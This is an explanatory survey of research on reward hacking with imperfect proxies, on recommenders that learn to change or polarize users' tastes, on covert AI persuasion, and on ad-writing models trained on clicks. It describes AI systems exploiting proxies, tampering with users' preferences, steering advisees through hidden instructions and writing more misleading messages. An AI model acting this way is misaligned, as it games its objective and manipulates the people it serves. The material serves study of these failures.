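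- For every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
- For every *u*, every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold *T* such that if *b*ₖ < *T*, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower.

The two statements are equivalent. "Compact" here means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. Given some technical assumptions, this condition holds, for example, when the value of a small increase in an attribute, relative to the cost of that increase, approaches zero as the attribute grows.

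An example from Neth helps show how much the clause about *b*ₖ matters. People care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, utility is *x* + *y*, and a state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Both start at 3, so utility is 6. If beauty can fall only to 2, maximizing the proxy raises happiness to 4 and leaves utility at 6. With a floor of 0, happiness rises to 4.25 and utility falls to 4.25. With a floor of −10, happiness rises to 4.32 and utility falls to −5.7. The proxy hardly changes between the last two cases, so it gives almost no sign of how much damage the lower floor allows.

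Neth argues that the theorem does not show that optimizing a proxy does harm in any particular world, because the real floors may be high enough to prevent it. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even with a floor of 0. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things get.

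Neth instead proposes checking whether any omitted attribute is above its floor in the best possible states. If one is, the first theorem guarantees that the proxy ends short of the best. This loss is relative to the best available option, so people may still be better off than at the start. Sometimes there is no loss. If *x* and *y* require the same resources but *y* is worth twice as much, a proxy that counts only *y* drives *x* to its floor, which is where people would want it.

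In the referees' reports on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that utility and cost always rise with every attribute. Another objected that the model assumes a system able to do almost anything, when existing systems had narrow tasks. The second objection was reasonable for recommenders in 2020, but it applies less to assistants that can act through many kinds of software.

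### Proxies that leave nothing out

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people value but weight the attributes differently than people do. If the recommender's proxy were 10*A* + 10*B* + *C* + *D*, the system would set *A* and *B* to about 7.0 and *C* and *D* to about 0.7. Utility would be 15.5, only a little higher than if the proxy left out *C* and *D*.

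Cross and colleagues prove how far such proxies can reduce utility when the set of possible states is bounded. The result depends on the states in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. A proxy of this type can drive utility to *η* or below exactly when at least one of those states is worth *η* or less. In the recommender, putting everything into *A* is such a state, since any increase in *B*, *C* or *D* would take something from *A*. That state is worth 10, so a proxy that values all four attributes can still halve the utility people had at the start.

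They also describe a restaurant run by an agent whose objective is to increase both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely. The proof shows that these proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how likely a designer is to end up with one. The proxy still rules out pure waste, because the system never settles where it could improve one attribute without worsening another.

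A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a world with three states. In a version with invented numbers, an agent waits about 100 steps for an opportunity, spends one step preparing, which gives a reward of -1, and then reaches a goal that gives 100, before waiting again. If it always moves on, its reward averages about 0.97 per step.

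Suppose the proxy gives the agent a reward of 5 for preparing, because preparation is usually a sign of progress. If the agent can't remain in the preparation state, this small error is harmless because the agent still goes on to the goal. If it can remain there, it prepares forever and collects 5 per step, while the true result is −1 per step, the worst possible outcome.

### Tests in simulated worlds

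Pan and colleagues tested proxies in 2022 by training programs on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies and made the programs more powerful, mostly by enlarging their neural networks. As the programs became more powerful, true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those it fell suddenly as the program switched to a different strategy.

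In one traffic task, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Smaller programs let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger programs stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and true reward fell under only one of these. The other five omitted a consideration, replaced it with another measure or checked it in only some places, and true reward fell under four of them. This fits the idea that leaving something out is worse than weighting it badly, but nine hand-made examples can't establish that.

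Of the experiments, only the traffic test from the first section varied the actions themselves. Finer steps of acceleration lowered true reward but not the proxy. The test covered one environment and one size of program. It also gave the program finer control of something it already controlled, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the program could, for example, close a road.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in a much larger set of small artificial worlds. They randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimized the proxy harder in stages. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward was lower under the strongest optimization than at an earlier stage.

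The figures of five in nine and one in five aren't directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues wrote proxies they thought might fail, while Karwowski and colleagues drew theirs at random. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real products fail. Karwowski and colleagues also varied the optimization pressure on the proxy rather than adding actions.

### Correlations that break under optimization

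In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, but the programs still exploited the difference between them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. Designers usually choose a proxy by thinking of ordinary behavior and finding a measure that correlates with their goal. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds correlate with shorter travel times.

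Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes measures that were never any good, and it doesn't count a disappointing result as hacking if the result still matches or beats the reference policy.

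The imaginary shop from the first section shows how the correlation can break. Suppose its old program showed products A, B and C to 33 percent of customers each and tried the pre-ticked box on the remaining 1 percent. Purchases and welfare then have a correlation of 0.34, so purchases still qualify as a proxy. The shop now updates the program in rounds, each time showing each option in proportion to the sales it brought in the round before.

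| Round | Customers shown the box | Purchase rate | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1% | 4.1% | 1.94 |
| 1 | 4% | 5.0% | 2.10 |
| 2 | 11% | 6.2% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 26% | 7.9% | 0.96 |

The first round helps customers, mainly because the program shows product C more often. But the box is now common enough that the correlation turns negative, at −0.36, and welfare falls below its original level in the second round. Reward hacking begins at that point, by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The purchase rate doesn't reveal the fall in welfare, because it rises in every round.

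*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact formula for updates in which a system imitates its own successes. A single update on a proxy improves the true reward if, under the system's behavior before the update, actions that do better than average on the proxy also tend to do better on the true reward. Because each update changes that behavior, a designer would have to check the correlation again before each round, using some measure of welfare.

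### Staying close to known behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to reward a system for raising the proxy and penalize it for departing from the reference policy. The system maximizes

proxy reward − *λ*√*χ*²

where *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the new behavior is from the old. To calculate it for the shop, square each option's new share, divide by its old share, add up the results and subtract 1. Showing everyone the box gives 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The weight *λ* is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy times √(1 − *r*²), so a weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty.

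Without the penalty, the shop's program shows everyone the box and welfare is −4. With the penalty, the best policy shows product B to 29 percent of customers, product C to 64 percent and the box to 7 percent. Average welfare is then 2.24, which is 0.30 higher than the 1.94 under the old program. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.17 in this case.

The theorem applies only if the reference policy sometimes took every action that the new policy takes, in the same situation. If the old program had never shown the box, the box's share would be zero, and calculating *χ*² would involve dividing by zero. The shop's records would cover only the three products, for which the correlation with welfare is 1. Those records would justify optimizing freely among the three products but would support no conclusion about the box.

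A system with such a penalty would either avoid a completely new action or need a new reference policy that includes it. Avoiding new actions protects customers from the box but also denies them the fourth product, which would sell at 8 percent and be worth +4. The penalty treats the two the same because they are equally unfamiliar. The shop could try each on a few customers, but it would have to measure their welfare as well as their purchases.

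Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of the system's actions in each situation with the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each combination of situation and action occurs. The difference matters when small changes add up, as in the insulin simulation, where a program can stay close to the reference policy at every step by giving only slightly less insulin, yet move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained models over long conversations or with tools.

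The table gives median true reward in three of their five test environments. Numbers closer to zero are better, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

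The penalty turned heavy losses into gains over the reference policy in all three tasks. For traffic and insulin, it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but for the pandemic only about 11 percent. Staying close to the reference policy gives up little improvement when good policies are similar to it, but much more when they are not. For these results, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward in each task, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

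### When wider choice does no harm

A new action does not always make an incomplete proxy more dangerous, as the four-attribute recommender shows. Suppose *C* and *D* are fixed at 5 and *B* is fixed at 1. The system raises *A* to 7, and utility is 18. If the developers let it change *B* as well, it sets *A* and *B* to 5, and utility rises to 20. The new action affects only attributes that the proxy counts, and *C* and *D* stay at 5.

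Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the omitted attributes stay constant and the proxy assigns the others the same value people do, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Keeping the omitted attributes constant is demanding, though. A NeurIPS referee gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The system would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

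Giving a system control over omitted attributes can also help people if those attributes were at the wrong level, but the effect depends on how far the system can lower them. Suppose *C* and *D* are fixed at 7, which limits *A* and *B* to 1 each and gives a utility of 16. If the system can lower *C* and *D* to 3, utility rises to 18.8. If it can lower them to 1, utility is unchanged at 16, and if it can lower them to 0, utility falls to 14.1.

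The best stopping point is when all four attributes equal 5. Until then, a little more *A* or *B* is worth more to people than the *C* or *D* it displaces, and afterwards it is worth less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people update the proxy as these relative values change, always including the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. They prove that frequent updates can keep utility rising if the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can respond. YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time and then to surveys were updates of this sort. But the referee who gave the example of the tree pointed out that people need to know the true utility function to work out which attributes matter most, and if they knew it, they could simply use it as the objective.

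Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates all policies equally. This standard is very strict, and a proxy can fail it even when maximizing that proxy leads to the best choice. Suppose product C in the shop were worth +3.5 to customers instead of +3. Purchases would still rank the three products correctly. But showing product A to 51 percent of customers and product C to 49 percent would sell slightly less than product B while giving customers more. Switching from that mixture to product B would therefore raise sales and leave customers worse off, which makes purchases hackable. The program would still end up showing everyone product C, the best choice.

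Safe simplifications exist when the list of policies is limited. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem in corrected form, with an extra condition that rules out some special lists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives credit only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice that scores higher is worth less to the owner. If the house gains a study, also worth 1 but earning no credit, the same proxy becomes hackable. It scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen and study together, although the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms are worth 2.

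Limiting how hard a system optimizes is another way to keep a flawed proxy useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that optimizing even a proxy with very little information about what people want can improve on the starting point, if a penalty keeps the system close enough to harmless behavior. They show that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them or how large the improvement would be. Their warning of catastrophe when optimization is not limited also rests on strong assumptions. The basic version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but people can usually judge an unfamiliar outcome partly by its resemblance to familiar ones.

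Greater ability sometimes helps without any such limit. In the Riverraid game, Pan and colleagues rewarded programs for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, though the true goal was a high score. Larger programs shot less but flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. A few programs found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

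## Whether recommenders learn to change their users, 2019 to 2026

The theorems in the last section use one fixed measure of what people value to evaluate every outcome. But people's tastes change, partly because of what they watch and read. A recommender can therefore raise its score either by finding items that suit its users or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media software was already changing its users. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a skeptical blog post, quotes the main passage. Russell wrote that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among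 the consequences.

### Russell's argument

The argument needs four premises:

- The company rewards its software for clicks over time.
- The items that users see affect what they like.
- Users with some tastes click more, because the software can predict them better.
- The software can learn from experience which items move users towards those tastes.

If all four are true, software that maximizes its reward will change its users, even if nobody at the company intended it.

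The third premise requires users to click reliably on something, not just to be predictable, since a user who ignores everything is also perfectly predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two other reasons why some tastes might bring the recommender more reward: more content may be available for them, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones.

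The fourth premise depends on how far ahead the recommender plans. In an invented example, a reader clicks on 40 percent of the articles that suit their present tastes. If the recommender instead begins with ten articles that annoy the reader, the reader clicks on only one of them but afterwards clicks on 60 percent of articles from their own political side.

| Articles shown | Clicks from serving present tastes | Clicks from changing tastes first |
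|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 12 | 13 |
| 100 | 40 | 55 |

Showing the reader annoying articles increases total clicks only over a run of more than 25 articles. To learn to do this, a recommender must be trained to maximize clicks over a run that long, and the training must credit a click on the thirtieth article partly to the third, which the reader probably ignored. A recommender that predicts only the next click does neither, so it would always rank the annoying articles last. It might still change the reader's tastes, but only as a side effect of showing the articles most likely to be clicked next.

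A recommender that can plan ahead has more options, even though its permissions are the same. It still only picks articles, but it can now choose sequences of articles whose reward comes late.

### Incentives that a short horizon hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the reliability of a seemingly simple safeguard, a short planning horizon. They call an incentive present if a behavior would raise a program's score, and hidden if the program would not learn that behavior even with unlimited training.

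In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. Always defecting averages −0.5 points per round, and always cooperating averages 0. The programs were trained to maximize only the current round's score, so they should have defected. Persistent cooperation would show that a program had learned to improve its own future circumstances.

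Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned only from the current round, but large groups often came to cooperate. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their earlier moves, so they scored well and the selection process copied them.

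A company selects in a similar way, though over far fewer rounds, when it runs several next-click recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Its engineers could still truthfully say that every version optimizes only for the next click.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated even without selection. It did so 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, although it optimized reward over only a single round. Because the program usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before.

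Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where readers grew more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and used the site more when it interested them more. Adding the selection process made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those trained with selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it.

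The mix of readers also changed, and usually only one type remained after a few hundred steps. This can happen without any reader changing their mind. If a site can predict half its readers with 90 percent accuracy and the other half with 50 percent, its average accuracy is 70 percent. If the second half leaves, the average rises to 90 percent.

The researchers tried to fix this by moving each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any benefit from its influence went to another program. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

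### Polarizing simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender meant to plan ahead. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' tastes. The definition avoids questions about the software's intentions, but it is hard to apply to a real service because nobody can train the service's recommender on users whose tastes are unaffected by recommendations.

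In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender could learn to change its users. It made 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Whenever users saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarize people, though they simplified it greatly. The harm therefore came from posts that users disliked, whereas the usual worry is that feeds show people only what they agree with.

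The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session with left-wing users to identify which side they were on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they had come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on types of user that were not included in training. It did not use the strategy on the centrist user, because the rule gave it no way to polarize someone in the middle.

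A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the source that had done best so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because training settled on tampering each time they repeated it, even though a harmless strategy did about as well. But the result also means that tampering brought little extra reward in an environment designed to make it possible. They also chose a training method that provably approaches the best strategy, and the methods that large services use have no such guarantee.

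### Estimating the change before release

Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to detect such a strategy before a company releases the recommender. In their simulation, each user's taste was a point on a circle, and users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. At two points on the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged.

The researchers compared two recommenders, one that maximized immediate engagement and one that planned ahead. They also trained a version of the planning recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes or from the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The table shows how well the items users chose matched three sets of tastes.

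| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured engagement would see only how well items scored against users' tastes at the time. On that measure, the recommender that planned ahead did 31 percent better than the one that pursued immediate engagement, even though the items had become worthless by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users towards the same point on the dial, but less far, so a short horizon reduced the drift without preventing it.

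With the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got 30 percent less engagement than it did without the penalty, and less than the short-sighted recommender. A company would need some reason other than engagement to adopt the penalty.

A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to forecast how their tastes would change under a new recommender. The forecasts overestimated the unpenalized recommender that planned ahead, giving it a total of 8.91 across the three measures when the true total was 6.33. But they still ranked it below the penalized one, which is the comparison a company would need before a release.

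All three studies used simulated users whose tastes the researchers had programmed to shift. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which planning ahead would lead to manipulation. The studies are good evidence that software can learn to exploit its influence on users where that influence exists and exploiting it helps the software meet its objective. Simulations can't establish how much influence real feeds have, or whether exploiting it helps them meet their objectives.

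### The shortage of evidence from real services

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. According to the blog post that quotes Russell, a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but existing ones probably did not. Its reasons are that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain might be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from serving their present tastes. Noise is a weaker objection for a service with a billion users, which can detect very small average effects. The comparison with present tastes is harder to answer, because Kasirzadeh and Evans' crude alternative did about as well as tampering.

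The change also has to last for the recommender to gain from it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people say they choose what to watch to influence their future recommendations, and psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. In the example of the annoyed reader, the recommender loses three clicks while changing the reader's tastes, then gains an extra 0.2 clicks per article. If the effect faded within 15 articles, the recommender would not regain the clicks it lost.

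Many deployed systems don't plan far enough ahead for Russell's argument to apply. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes ranking by the chance of brief engagement as common in the industry. But YouTube has credited videos with hours of later viewing, and *Impatient Bandits* also describes how the audio service Spotify optimized recommendations for listening over months. Spotify's engineers assumed that recommendations help users by starting lasting habits, and trained a model to predict how strong a habit each item would start. Engagement rose in tests on users.

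Spotify's system meets the requirement for a long horizon, and it benefits when users form habits. It is less clear whether the system changes their preferences, since someone who discovers a podcast and then listens every week may have had a taste for it all along. The blog post likewise distinguishes informing people about new YouTube channels from changing what they would want if they knew what existed.

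The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues provides better evidence of influence. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current events.

A deployed feed can therefore change opinions. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the algorithm had learned to do this because users whose opinions changed clicked more. A feed that promoted conservative posts for any other reason could have had the same effect. The researchers also found no significant change in party loyalty or in hostility between the parties, which one might expect to increase if the feed were making users more extreme, as Russell described.

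### Other explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a service's records show that a user watches more political videos and clicks more reliably each month. The recommender may have changed the user, but the user may also have grown interested in politics during an election, or followed new accounts on a friend's advice. Uploaders may also have learned to make political videos that draw more clicks, as publishers and parties adapted to Facebook's new metric in 2018.

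The recommender may also have changed its estimate of the user while the user stayed the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper traces this to the recommender, which had learned from what people did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. Someone looking only at engagement might have concluded that the campaign had persuaded people.

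Outside researchers rarely have the data to separate these explanations. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's recommender had made it harder over time for book buyers to change their tastes. It is one of the few studies of a commercial system, but it had access to only a biased fraction of the recommender's data. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, found that the evidence for the first three is mixed and that almost every paper defines them differently.

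A company could run a better test by randomly assigning users to a short-sighted recommender or one that plans ahead. After several months, it would show both groups the same random selection of items. If the groups then chose differently, the recommenders had changed the users and not just their estimates of the users.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) directly tested whether slow, unannounced persuasion works on people, though they used a chatbot rather than a feed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly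 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This counts against the idea that small nudges inevitably add up to a large change of mind. It is less informative about feeds, which choose the topic. The chatbot had to wait for users to raise the policy, and some may hardly have discussed it. The researchers had also told it to argue against every user's view, whereas a recommender trained on clicks could learn which users are easiest to move and leave the rest alone, as Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender did with the centrist. An opinion about one policy also differs from a taste for a type of video.

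The shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations, about three and a half times as large as the shift in the other experiment, and took about seven weeks. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the two experiments and the people who shifted on X had previously used the chronological feed.

Covert influence can be strong when people have asked for help with a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points. The eight-week campaign was probably weaker because its subject seldom had the user's attention. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the political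 risk, because people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly finds no sign that AI is as persuasive outside studies as it is within them. A feed depends less on users' cooperation, since people open it without knowing what it will show them.

### Which preferences should count

Even with perfect data, people could still disagree about whether to judge a recommender by users' original tastes or their later ones. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the unpenalized recommender that planned ahead scored highest when judged by users' tastes at the time and lowest when judged by the tastes they started with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this problem. Its model replaces the single reward function used in standard models of decisions over time with one for each state of a person's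 preferences, so the same step can score differently under the person's earlier and later preferences.

If a recommender were judged only by its users' later preferences, any successful manipulation would be justified. Using only their original preferences would treat all learning as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own and would be badly served by a recommender tied to their old tastes. Carroll and colleagues' comparison with a random feed allows for some natural change, but few people would choose a random feed as the standard for how their tastes should develop.

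*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, whatever the direction. This avoids ranking a person's earlier and later selves, but someone still has to choose the baseline. The limit would equally restrict a recommender that gradually taught someone to enjoy difficult music and one that made them angrier.

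## Systems that write the sales message, 2023 to 2026

The chatbot that spent eight weeks covertly arguing about economic policy wrote its own words, whereas a recommender can only choose items that come with titles and descriptions somebody else wrote. A language model, a program that learns to write from large amounts of text, can write the description itself and give each reader a different one.

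A system that writes its own messages has far more possible actions than one that picks from a list. A recommender with a million videos has a million choices at each step. A system that writes 30-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000³⁰, or 10¹²⁰. Almost all of these messages are nonsense, but there are too many sensible ones for anyone to review in advance. In the imaginary shop, a developer had to add the pre-ticked box, and a manager could have refused it. A system that writes sales text can produce "only one left" from its first day, whether or not it is true.

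Purchases are also a worse proxy when the system credited with a sale has written the description, because the sale may show only that the description was flattering.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers were training programs to write advertisements that draw clicks. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, describes a 2020 system that rewrote existing advertisements to draw more clicks. The system learned from pairs of advertisements whose click rates differed by more than 10 percent.

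In November 2023, Meta gave Facebook's advertisers Text Generation, a feature that uses a language model to suggest other versions of the text an advertiser types in. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions at once. The first model only imitated examples that followed instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

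Some advertisers had already tested several texts with the same picture, title and audience. For each pair of texts, the researchers marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They then trained a second program, the reward model, to give every text a score *r* such that

chance that text *a* beats text *b* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*_b − *r*_a))

A text that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 percent of the time. Finally, they had AdLlama write advertisements and adjusted it to increase

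score − *β* × (distance from the earlier model) − *α* × (length)

Chatbot developers already use the distance penalty. AdLlama tended to write too much, presumably because longer texts scored well, so the researchers had to correct the proxy with the length penalty before any customer saw the results.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per hundred views. Given the standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 13 percent.

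Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their text, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Facebook's delivery system favors the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They don't report what people bought after clicking or whether they were happy with it. Suppose 100,000 people see an advertisement, 3,100 click on it and 155 of those buy. A new text brings 3,300 clicks. If purchases rise to 165, the extra visitors were as likely to buy as the others. If purchases stay at 155, the new text brought 200 more clicks but no more sales. The click rate is the same in both cases, and even purchase counts wouldn't show whether buyers were satisfied.

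YouTube had the same difficulty with clicks, but its uploaders wrote the misleading titles, whereas AdLlama both writes the text and learns from the clicks. Meta's advertisers still have to approve each version. They know the product, so they can catch false claims, but they have less reason to remove exaggeration because they profit from the sale.

AdLlama learned from a fixed set of records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that later models could learn continuously from the results of their own advertisements and try formats absent from those records. Such a model could discover helpful wording that nobody had thought of, or misleading wording, and it would be rewarded for either if more people clicked.

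Other developers have moved towards measures that matter more to sellers. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a model that learns to write ad text with a higher click rate than text written by people. *RELATE* (2026) adds the conversion rate, the share of people who go on to buy or sign up, along with scores for quality and diversity. Measuring the conversion rate would reveal the 200 wasted clicks in the example, but it would not detect a misleading text that sells.

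### Training on simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A larger model role-played 20 people with different biographies, comparing two messages at a time and giving reasons for each choice.

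El and Zou trained each model in two ways. The simpler method trained it to write more like the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. A separate model then judged whether new messages contained claims that the product description, biography or article did not support. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

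The table gives the results for text feedback. The second column shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Preferred after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
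| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Llama's 14 percent relative rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The rise is also weakly supported. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of pitches, and in two of the three runs it flagged 2.54 percent both before and after training. The rise for Qwen's social media posts is much better supported, because all three runs after training gave figures close to 4.8 percent.

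The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The simulated customers didn't buy anything, and the 6.3 percent is how far the model's win rate exceeded 50 percent in these comparisons. The two figures also come from different training methods. With the simpler method, which produced the 6.3 percent figure, misrepresentation rose only from 2.28 to 2.41 percent.

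In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case left out the material. After the simpler training, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised soft, flexible silicone, even though silicone was not in the product description.

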